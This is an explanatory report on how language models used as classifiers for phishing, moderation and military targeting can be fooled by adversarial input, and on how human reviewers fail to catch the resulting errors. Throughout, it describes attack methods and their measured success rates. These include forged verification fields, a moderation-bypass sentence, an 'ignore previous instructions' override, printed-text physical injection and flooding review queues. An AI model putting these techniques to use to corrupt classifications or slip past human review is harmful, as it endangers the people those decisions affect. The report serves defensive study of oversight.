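# Human oversight of language models that make high-stakes classifications under adversarial input

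## What the models classify and how their input can be manipulated

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, until it can continue, summarise or answer questions about the material a user gives it. Organisations also use these models as classifiers. The model reads a case and assigns it to a category, such as phishing or legitimate for an email, or military or civilian for a building. This category is the model's verdict. Human oversight here means that a person checks the verdicts, or at least can overrule them, when serious action depends on them.

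People with a stake in a model's classification often supply part of its input. A fraudster writes the email that the model screens, and an army under observation decides where to park its trucks. Input is adversarial when someone writes or alters it to cause a wrong classification. If it fools the model, the human reviewer is the last safeguard, but the reviewer may never see the adversarial material, or may see it and trust the model anyway.

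### Turning a language model into a classifier

A classification model is given a question, a set of allowed answers and the content to judge. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this set-up for a model that OpenAI trained specifically for such work. The developer writes a policy containing instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and a few borderline examples. The developer then puts the policy in one message and the content in another. The policy also specifies the form of the answer, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The guide advises developers to add a path to manual review for ambiguous cases.

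Older classifiers inferred a dividing line from thousands of labelled examples, without ever receiving the written rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents flexibility as the main advantage of giving the model a written policy instead, since a developer can change the policy without retraining. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The flexibility also creates a security risk, because a program that takes its rule from text may take it from text other than the developer's policy.

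A general-purpose model that a developer prompts to return a verdict is an LLM judge. A typed decision model writes no text at all and returns only probabilities for answers that the developer fixed in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared several LLM judges with Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev answers yes/no questions, chooses among up to 255 options, or places a case on a scale of up to ten levels. For a choice among *n* options it also reports a confidence, which depends on the highest of the probabilities, *p*:

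confidence = (*n* × *p* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The confidence is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. With three options and a highest probability of 0.80, it is 0.70. An LLM judge can also generate a confidence number if the prompt asks for one, but Li and colleagues regard this self-reported probability as weaker evidence than the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates.

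Thresholds then turn the probability into an action. Under the vendor's strict policy, which the same study applied to every system, a probability of 0.35 that a message is harmful sends it to review, and a probability of 0.70 blocks it. Messages below 0.35 pass without anyone looking at them.

A classification is high-stakes when errors have serious consequences, there is little time to check, and nobody can undo the action that follows. Military decision-support systems, which make recommendations but leave the decision to a person, can meet all three conditions. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes software that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Security teams use models to identify phishing emails and real intrusions in a stream of alerts. In medicine, a model may advise how urgently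 a patient needs care. Online platforms use models to apply their rules to posts, but a moderator can restore posts the software wrongly removed.

### One field report, from observer to action

In an invented case, an army's observer watching a village sends a message saying that two trucks have stopped at a barn on the northern edge and six men are carrying long crates inside. A drone photographs the barn. Software puts the message and the photograph into a file, together with intercepted phone calls and posts by residents. A language model summarises the file and then must classify the barn as a weapons store, a civilian building, or undetermined. It returns "weapons store" with a probability of 0.80 and two sentences of explanation. An officer reads the verdict and the summary, then orders a strike, sends another drone, or leaves the barn alone.

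An adversary can write to this chain at most of its stages.

| Stage | What happens | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The drone photographs the barn | Cover the trucks, build a decoy, or put up a sign with printed words |
| Author | The observer describes what is visible | Feed the observer a false story, or recruit the observer |
| Collection | Software adds phone calls and posts | Publish false posts, or stage a call for the eavesdroppers |
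| Extraction | Software turns documents and images into text | Hide words where software finds them and people do not |
| Model | The model returns a verdict | Corrupt the model's training data, which takes far more access |
| Review | The officer reads the summary | Flood the queue with false alarms, or bribe the officer |

The attacks in the first four rows are easier to carry out because, apart from recruiting the observer, they require no insider and no access to the army's computers. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, make a similar division for police work, where the evidence comes from a suspect's own devices. They distinguish attacks through the evidence, the tools, the model and the human examiner, and point out that only the first is easy for an ordinary suspect.

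Such an attacker normally cannot change the question, the list of answers or the thresholds, but may well know them. Li and colleagues assume in their tests that the attacker cannot change them. TypeSafe AI publishes its recommended questions, and a commercial product comes with the same prompts for every customer, so anyone who buys a copy can study it. Secret prompts in a military system make an attack harder to prepare, but they don't close any of the entry points.

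### Why a model may obey the material it judges

A language model receives the developer's question and the content as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and computes which token is likely to come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. This is prompt injection, adversarial input containing instructions that the model may follow instead of treating as data.

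*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this weakness to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Programmers prevent it by setting the command's structure first, so that the database can treat the user's words only as data.

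*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for language models. Software can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers label passages to mark which come from the operator and which come from outside documents. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, not from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful practice, but not as a hard boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be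 perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed against a given model on a given task, which only tests can determine.

The common advice is therefore to put the safeguard outside the model, by limiting what the surrounding software may do with its output. This helps a good deal with an email assistant, since a model without access to a secret file cannot leak it. It helps much less with a classifier, because the attacker wants one of the allowed answers, which the system has to be able to return. Wu and Lim (2026) attacked Jev in this way and concluded in *Decision Hijacking* that a fixed set of answers changes the risk of prompt injection without removing it.

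### Commands, false statements and altered objects

An adversary can plant a falsehood that contains no instruction. For example, someone posing as a resident of the village might post that the crates at the barn hold irrigation pipe. The model may accept this and return "civilian building", and a human analyst might do the same. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish falsehoods from instructions by their effect on the reader. A doctored location coordinate misleads anyone who takes it at face value, while a note that tells the model to disregard a label takes over the model's task. The wording alone does not always show which kind of manipulation it is. A human examiner reads the statement that a file "has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order.

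Many detectors search for text that behaves like an instruction, so they miss a plain lie that contains none. To check the irrigation story, the army needs other evidence about the barn, such as a second photograph or an independent source.

Adversaries can manipulate a vision model's input by altering images or the objects that a camera records. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Russia had laid tyres on its parked bombers because many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Moore's larger complaint was that retraining can be too slow. If the military needs six months to retrain a model against tyres, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

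The programs in that case matched images and were not language models. A language model that accepts images can also misread a disguised object, and it has a further weakness because it reads any words in the picture. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that printed text on ordinary objects can act as a command, even though the attacker had no access to the system and did not know what its user would ask. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes similar attacks on self-driving vehicles and drones. A sign on the barn could therefore be both an altered object and a prompt injection.

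Reviewers cannot see some of these manipulations. White text on a white page is invisible to a person who opens the document, but text-extraction software passes it to the model. Breitinger and colleagues call this a perception gap and conclude that human review does not help against it, at least while the examiner sees only the rendered page. The model can also miss evidence that a person would see. In one of their demonstrations, the model received every file as text, so it could not view the photographs that contradicted a planted note. Any examiner who opened the photographs would have seen the contradiction.

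Different attackers want different errors. The tyres are meant to cause a miss, in which a real threat is classified as harmless. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, most likely to lure missiles away from the real ones. The silhouettes are meant to cause a false alarm, in which something harmless is classified as a threat. In the village, the men who store rockets in the barn want a miss. A rival of the barn's owner may want a false alarm, so that the army attacks the barn.

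Li and colleagues add two attacker goals that directly concern the reviewer. An attacker may try to push so much ordinary traffic into the review queue that staff have less attention for the cases that matter, or may try to make the model give a wrong verdict with high confidence. If the army sends only verdicts with a confidence below 0.70 to a second analyst, a wrong verdict at 0.75 never reaches that analyst.

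### The person in, on or out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched these groups to the terms in the US weapons directive, which calls the second a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and the third an "autonomous weapon system", though the latter term also covers supervised weapons.

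The labels describe who may intervene, but that person may not do so in practice. *Losing Humanity* counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop supervises it so little that it operates as if nobody were there. A person in the loop of a decision-support system may also have limited control. The officer in the example must approve the strike, but the model has already selected which facts to put in the summary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human is involved, and that time pressure makes it difficult to verify the systems' recommendations independently.

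Escalation combines these arrangements by sending only some cases to a human reviewer. Under the thresholds given earlier, a person examines messages with a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.70, and the software handles the rest alone. If an attacker lowers a harmful message's probability from 0.80 to 0.30, no person reviews it, so the attacker has to deceive only the software.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make two opposite mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Reviewers may follow wrong advice or overlook problems that the system did not flag. For example, the officer may approve the strike although the photograph shows pipes, or may never open a file that the model has marked as civilian. An attacker can therefore succeed with an imperfect deception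 if the officer accepts the model's verdict without looking closely.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's correct advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term for a preference they found for human forecasters over statistical ones. Many people chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

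Later experiments often use a simpler measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every time a participant followed incorrect advice as automation bias and every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. This makes the two easy to compare, but it leaves out problems that people miss because the machine didn't flag them, and it doesn't distinguish participants who had doubts about the case from those who distrust machines. An attacker could also exploit this distrust by planting false alarms about barns for a week, after which an officer may dismiss a true one.

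## How the errors of model and reviewer combine

The officer with the barn file has a verdict of "weapons store" at 0.80 and must decide whether that is enough for a strike. That depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be. The usual rule, which Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sometimes the rule means acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

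### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the barn is a weapons store, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A strike is a mistake only if the barn is civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving the barn alone is a mistake only if it holds weapons, so that costs *p* × *M* on average. The strike is the cheaper choice when

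(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the army considers destroying a civilian building nine times as bad as missing a weapons store, the threshold is 9/10, and a verdict at 0.80 does not justify a strike. In computer security, a missed break-in is usually worse than a wasted investigation. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 1/50, and analysts should look into an alert that has a 2% chance of being real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula to set the threshold for security alerts, instead of the customary 0.5.

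Even correct decisions can have costs, such as the cost of treating a patient who really is ill. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which studies how to detect an irregular heartbeat, therefore counts only how much more each mistake costs than the correct decision. Its threshold for classifying a case as positive falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%.

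A case can also be sent to a reviewer, at a cost *R*. If the reviewer were always right, review would have a lower expected cost than ignoring the case when *R* < *p* × *M*, and a lower expected cost than acting at once when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *F*. Cases with a probability between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F* should then go to review. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review in a system that blocks prompt injections. With those costs and a perfect reviewer, every case between 0.005 and 0.5 should go to review. The vendor's strict policy for Jev sends messages between 0.35 and 0.70 to review. That range would suit a task in which either kind of error costs about three times as much as a review, but few people would put the cost of a mistaken air strike that low.

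All of these thresholds depend on *p* being accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold does not guarantee error rates when a model's probabilities are overconfident. An attacker makes this worse by planting a falsehood, which changes *p* but not the threshold.

### Rare threats and false alarms

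Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose one object in 10,000 is hostile, and a model flags 99% of hostile objects and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million objects, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a medical test and then for computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from two attempted break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise a false alarm on only one harmless entry in 100,000. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would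 stop caring when the alarm went off. Axelsson did not test this prediction, but notes that security specialists had long advised defeating electronic alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

The base rate also affects what a probability of 0.80 means. Test sets often contain far more threats than real traffic does. In the one Lan and colleagues used, 88% of the inputs were attacks. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Suppose half of the buildings in a test set are weapons stores, and the model gives a building a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only one building in 100 is a weapons store in the region around the village, the formula lowers the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

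This conversion assumes that weapons stores look the same in the region as in the test set. If someone disguises a store, that assumption is false, and correcting for the base rate cannot make the figure accurate.

### Multiplying the two error rates

If the reviewer never overturns a correct verdict, a final error requires both that the model is wrong and that the reviewer accepts its verdict:

P(final error) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer accepts, given model wrong)

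The last term is the rate at which the reviewer accepts wrong verdicts. The table compares accidental errors with attacked cases, using illustrative figures rather than measured ones.

| | Model wrong | Reviewer catches | Reviewer accepts | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental errors | 2% | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Attacked cases | 40% | 30% | 70% | 28% |

The final error rate is 70 times as high under attack, because the model makes 20 times as many errors and the reviewer misses 3.5 times as large a share of them. An organisation that had tested its reviewers only on accidental errors would expect them to catch 80% of errors under attack too, and would predict a final error rate of 8% instead of 28%.

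The overall error rate can look low even when attacks cause many of the errors. If an adversary attacks one case in 100, the error rate across all cases is only about 0.7%, but the attacked cases produce roughly 40% of the final errors.

Real reviewers also overturn some correct verdicts. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, include this in a model of specialists who read breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious spots:

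P(final error) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given model wrong) + P(model right) × P(reviewer wrong, given model right)

If the reviewer in the table also overturns 5% of correct verdicts, review increases errors when there is no attack. In 100 unattacked cases, the reviewer catches 1.6 errors on average and adds 4.9, so the error rate rises from 2% to 5.3%. In 100 attacked cases, the reviewer catches 12 errors on average and adds 3, so the rate falls from 40% to 31%. Review is therefore more useful under attack, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors. This calculation weights all errors equally, although some are usually worse than others.

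Strigini and colleagues also show that improving the software may hardly help. In their invented but realistic example, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times more reliable on easy X-rays only lowers this to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on those images when the software fails. The same improvement on the difficult X-rays, which are a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%. Improving the software helps most on cases where the reader depends on it, and an attacker can look for those cases.

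### When both read the same record

Strigini and colleagues explain why testing the model and the reviewer separately and multiplying their error rates gives a wrong estimate of how often both err, even if neither influences the other. If each errs on 2% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard, then each errs on 6.8% of all cases. Multiplying gives 0.46% for cases where both err, but the true figure is about 2.5%, because they tend to fail on the same hard cases.

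Medical and safety research has found that people and models make overlapping errors. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between errors on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, it was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. A human reviewer therefore adds more than a second model would, but less than a reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the model's. On 12.7% of all questions, unaided groups of three people were right and the model was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports 8.9% for its own tasks. These shares are the most that combining human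 and model answers could have added to the model's accuracy.

Tampering can make an easy case hard for both the model and the reviewer. The post about irrigation pipe misleads the model, and the officer then reads the same post in the file. The model's verdict also influences the reviewer. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a model's output corrected about a fifth of its errors, compared with more than a third for people working alone, although the study was not designed to prove that the output caused the difference.

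The officer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one such barn in ten holds weapons, and the observer's message about crates is nine times as likely if this barn holds weapons as if it doesn't. The message raises the odds of weapons from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. If the officer treats the model's verdict as a second report of equal weight, the odds rise to 9:1, or 90%, the threshold for a strike in the earlier example. But if the model had only the message to go on, its verdict adds no evidence and the probability is still 50%.

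A second drone photograph is new evidence because the person who wrote the false post does not control it. If the photograph exposes nine in ten deceptions, whether or not the officer had noticed them, the final error rate in attacked cases drops from 28% to 2.8%. Most of this gain disappears if the attacker has also laid pipes over the crates. The number of sources therefore matters less than whether one person could have tampered with all of them.

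*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This stops the recommendation from influencing that judgement, but the reviewer still relies on the same tampered record as the machine. The paper also suggests inserting known faults to measure how many the reviewers catch. To estimate the acceptance rate under attack, an organisation would have to insert realistic deceptions, because testing with ordinary mistakes would overestimate how well its reviewers detect attacks.

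### Flooding the reviewers

An analyst who needs six minutes for each case can review 80 in an eight-hour day. The 10,098 alarms in the base-rate example would keep about 126 analysts busy for a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes what happens when there are fewer reviewers than the work requires:

next backlog = current backlog + new review work − reviewing capacity

with a minimum of zero. If 70 cases arrive each day, one analyst keeps up. If an attacker adds 30 harmless cases that look suspicious, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten days there are 200 cases waiting, and a new alarm about the barn waits two and a half days, by which time the trucks may have gone. The analyst could get through all 100 daily cases by cutting the time for each from six minutes to 4.8, but would probably catch fewer errors, and the attacker can always send more.

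*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to bound the reviewers' workload by limiting how much each identified person may submit for review and attaching a cost to anything above the limit. This could work on a platform that requires users to prove who they are, but an army cannot limit how many decoys the enemy uses. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies congestion in content moderation and takes waiting time into account when deciding which posts to send to a person.

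Long queues also tire people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects the actions of an AI coding agent, such as deleting files. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of cases, 25 in the main example, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it escalated every action.

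In Turan's simulated attack, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer starts making mistakes. But at the lower rate, more dangerous actions pass without review. No people took part in the study, and its central result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The 125 test actions were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

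### Wrong verdicts with high confidence

Sending a model's low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer works only if those verdicts are the ones most likely to be wrong. A convincing lie in the input can make the model confident in a wrong verdict, because its confidence reflects how strongly the input favours one answer.

In 100 of the attacked cases from the table, the model gives 40 wrong verdicts. If half of these have a confidence above the threshold for review, 20 skip review and would remain even if the reviewer were perfect. The reviewer sees the other 20 and catches 30% of them, or six. That leaves 34 errors, compared with 28 if the reviewer had seen all 40.

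Measurements on real models suggest that the problem is serious. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a low-confidence alarm, which missed between about a third and nearly three-quarters of the verdicts that a simple planted note had changed. Lan and colleagues could reduce missed attacks to 1% only by escalating more than 91.8% of all inputs, which brings back the problem of capacity. Their reviewer was a language model set to be very cautious, and the combined system still blocked more than 40% of the harmless inputs.

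### Trust that follows past performance

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's acceptance rate as fixed, except for the effect of tiredness. In practice it also depends on how well the model has done recently, which research on attacks has paid little attention to. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, filtered a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial input by keywords and by the similarity of each abstract to six topics concerning people, then checked the remaining papers by hand. Only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors. The automatic filters may have dropped some relevant papers, but they would have to have dropped hundreds to raise the share much.

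Fan and colleagues propose a framework in which a person keeps a running score of how far to rely on the model. After each case, the score moves towards the model's latest performance:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest assessment

A larger α gives old experience more weight. The full framework adds the person's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and time pressure to the latest assessment. The person adopts the model's verdict if the score is above a threshold and otherwise decides alone.

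The timing of an attack affects the total number of errors. Suppose the reviewer errs on 10% of cases and the model on 20%, an attacked verdict is always wrong, and one visible error destroys the reviewer's trust in the model for the rest of a ten-case series. If the attack comes on the first case, it causes one error and the reviewer decides the other nine cases alone, for an expected total of 1.9 errors. If it comes on the last case, the reviewer follows the model throughout, and the expected total is 2.8. When the model is more accurate than the reviewer, an early attack does more damage than a late one because it drives the reviewer away from good advice.

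In simulations of ten cases with the same error rates of 10% and 20%, Fan and colleagues found that two attacks did the most damage. Further attacks added nothing or even reduced the damage, because the simulated person stopped relying on the model. The best time for an attacker to make the two attacks was at the beginning and the end, since correct verdicts in between let trust recover.

All of these results come from simulations, and the researchers chose the rules for trust rather than fitting them to real people. The simulations also assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's and that the attack cannot deceive the reviewer. Both assumptions make human review look more effective. An officer who reads the false post about irrigation pipe may believe it, and distrusting the model would then not prevent the error.

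The framework also requires the person to find out how well the model did. If the officer leaves the barn alone and nobody discovers the weapons, the model's record still looks perfect, and the attacker can use the same lie about the next barn.

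## Laboratory attacks on models that return a verdict

To measure how easily an attacker can change a model's verdicts, researchers run the model on cases whose correct category they know. They then add adversarial text to the same cases, run the model again and count the verdicts that changed as the attacker wanted. They usually leave out cases that the model got wrong before the attack, because an attacker doesn't need to alter a phishing email that the model already misses. An attack success rate of 20% then means that one in five correct verdicts became wrong.

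Three studies from September and October 2026 tested laboratory attacks on Jev, a typed decision model. Success rates ranged from zero to 43%, except for one attack text that exceeded 90% on some tasks. Much of this variation comes from how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker could learn from each.

### What the attacker can find out

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first level, the attacker sees only what the system does with a message, such as blocking it. At the second, the attacker also knows the questions the model answers. Li and colleagues treat this second level as the realistic default for Jev, whose recommended questions are public. At the third, the attacker pays to use the same model and tests texts privately before the real attack. This is cheap with Jev, which costs about four cents per million tokens of input.

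An attacker can write a fixed attack in advance and send it without any feedback, but an adaptive attack requires access to the model's probabilities or at least its verdicts. Men who store rockets in a barn, for example, would not normally learn how an army's model had classified the barn. But if the army uses a commercial model, they could practise on their own copy.

### Errors and unstable verdicts without an attack

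Li and colleagues sent the same attack texts to Jev, five LLM judges and two small classifiers that Meta built for safety filtering, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The four tasks were moderating requests to a chatbot, looking for hidden instructions in the output of software tools, choosing an AI agent's next action, and sorting emails into phishing and legitimate. Each condition had 100 cases, and the study took 64,478 calls to the models.

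The table gives the results before any attack. "Changed on re-run" is the share of verdicts that differed when the researchers sent the same input again.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Phishing flagged | Legitimate emails flagged | Changed on re-run (requests / emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 62% | 0% | 1.0% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 64% | 0% | 7.5% / 4.0% |
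| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 61% | 0% | 5.5% / 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 1% | 5.8% / 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 77% | 1% | 4.8% / 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 81% | 0% | 8.6% / 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | not tested | 52% | 10% | not tested / 0% |

Even without an attack on the model, Jev missed 38% of the phishing emails, and the best system missed 19%. Jev also flagged 27% of the harmless requests, more than any other system. Those requests came from a collection designed to resemble harmful ones, so this figure probably overstates its false alarm rate in ordinary traffic.

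The low false-alarm rates on email give limited reassurance. A system that wrongly flagged 3% of all legitimate emails would still produce no false alarms in about one in 20 samples of 100 legitimate emails. In an inbox where one email in 100 is phishing, a 3% false-alarm rate would give Jev nearly five false alarms for every phishing email it caught.

The re-runs provide a baseline: an attack has to change more verdicts than re-running the model does. If an LLM judge changes 8% of its verdicts when re-run on the same input, researchers can't attribute a 5% success rate to the attack, but almost all of a 5% success rate against Jev would come from the attack. An organisation that uses an LLM judge also has to accept that the same report may get a different verdict an hour later.

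### Forged verdicts on moderation and on phishing

On moderation tasks, telling the model to ignore its question failed against every system. Neither commands nor excuses, such as claiming to be a researcher, got more than 6% of the blocked requests past any system.

Li and colleagues had more success when they left the harmful request in place and added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. This got 56% of the blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, 15–28% past the GLM judges and 9% past Jev. These figures may overstate how often the judges were wrong, because an answer that explains only why people do something dangerous may be harmless. The researchers did not check what a chatbot would have written in reply.

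Another attack exploited Jev's input format, which is a set of named data fields. An attacker who controls some of this input can add a field that looks like the result of an earlier check. On the moderation task, none of eight such forgeries got any request past Jev, and two raised its estimate of how likely the message was to be an attack.

The same kind of forgery worked for phishing. Of the emails that Jev had flagged, 19% got through with a forged moderation verdict, 24% with a forged verdict from an earlier moderation service, and 29% with both. Fields containing a conclusion about the email, such as a spam check with a clean result, succeeded more often (10–13% of cases) than fields containing only a claim of authority, such as an administrator's approval (3–5%).

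Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of judgement each task requires. Moderation follows rules, and a request for help with a crime breaks the rule whatever else the message contains. Phishing has no single decisive sign, so the model must weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. A forged spam check then becomes one more piece of evidence. It may be persuasive because real mail systems attach such results to emails.

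This explanation is plausible but rests on one phishing collection in English. The decision rules also differed. A request passes moderation only if all four of Jev's harm probabilities are below 0.35, while a phishing email needs only one probability below 0.5 to pass. Some of the apparent robustness on moderation may therefore come from the stricter rule. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the forgeries on a rule-based task with a single question.

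A model's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. The combined forgery got 33% of flagged phishing past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8–11% past the GLM judges. Adding a sentence that described the email as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught, the largest effect in the study. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and a similar one raised the share of hidden instructions that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%.

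The attack success rate also leaves out the threats that a system misses even without an attack. Of 100 phishing emails, Jev flags 62 without an attack and about 44 with the combined forgery. GLM-5.1 flags 81 without an attack and at least 72 with the forgery.

The barn file resembles the phishing task more than the moderation task, because no single fact settles what the building is. A forged line stating that another unit had already inspected the barn and found it empty would correspond to the forged spam check. No published test of this kind has used these forgeries on military files, so the comparison is only an analogy.

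### Whether low confidence would alert a reviewer

An organisation can send every verdict with a confidence below 0.70 to a person. Li and colleagues tested whether this rule would have caught the strongest attack on Jev in moderation, the sentence asking for a general explanation. The attack weakened the verdict on 19 of the 79 requests that Jev had flagged. Twelve dropped from "block" to "review", and seven passed. Jev's confidence was below 0.70 on all seven, so the rule would have sent them to a person.

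This result supports escalation, but only for one attack on one task. The researchers did not repeat the measurement on phishing, where the forgeries worked best. For a choice between two options, Jev's confidence is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the higher probability, so a confidence of 0.70 requires a probability of 0.85. If a forgery raised the probability of "legitimate" to 0.80, a person would review the email, but at 0.90 nobody would. The 29% success rate includes every email that crossed 0.5, so it does not show how many would have skipped review. The low-confidence alarm that Yao and colleagues tested on other models missed many altered verdicts.

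Li and colleagues also tried to fill the review queue. They took harmless requests and added a sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The GLM judges then refused to pass 19–31% of the harmless requests, up from 9–12%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no change beyond their normal variation.

### Small margins and limited searches

Wu and Lim studied a different kind of verdict, in which Jev must choose an AI agent's next action just after the agent has read a web page, email or other outside content. Of the three options, one completes the user's task, one repeats the agent's previous action, and one does what the attacker wants. Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals with 17 situations to make 510 cases.

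The plain attack text made Jev choose the attacker's action in nine cases (1.8%). When Wu and Lim added an order to ignore all previous instructions before the text, Jev chose the attacker's action in none. The same order strengthens attacks on some text-writing models, so an attacker who copied it from earlier research would have done worse against Jev than one who used the plain text.

Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities. For each case, a program tried 24 rewrites from a set of 72 combinations of openings, endings and repetitions, and kept a change if it raised the probability of the attacker's action. To exclude lucky results, they ran each final text five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's action at least three times. Successes doubled from nine to 18, or 3.5%. Both rates are uncertain, with ranges of 0–6.3% and 0–10%, because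 the successes were concentrated in a few attacker goals.

Success depended strongly on the initial margin:

margin = P(safe action) − P(attacker's action)

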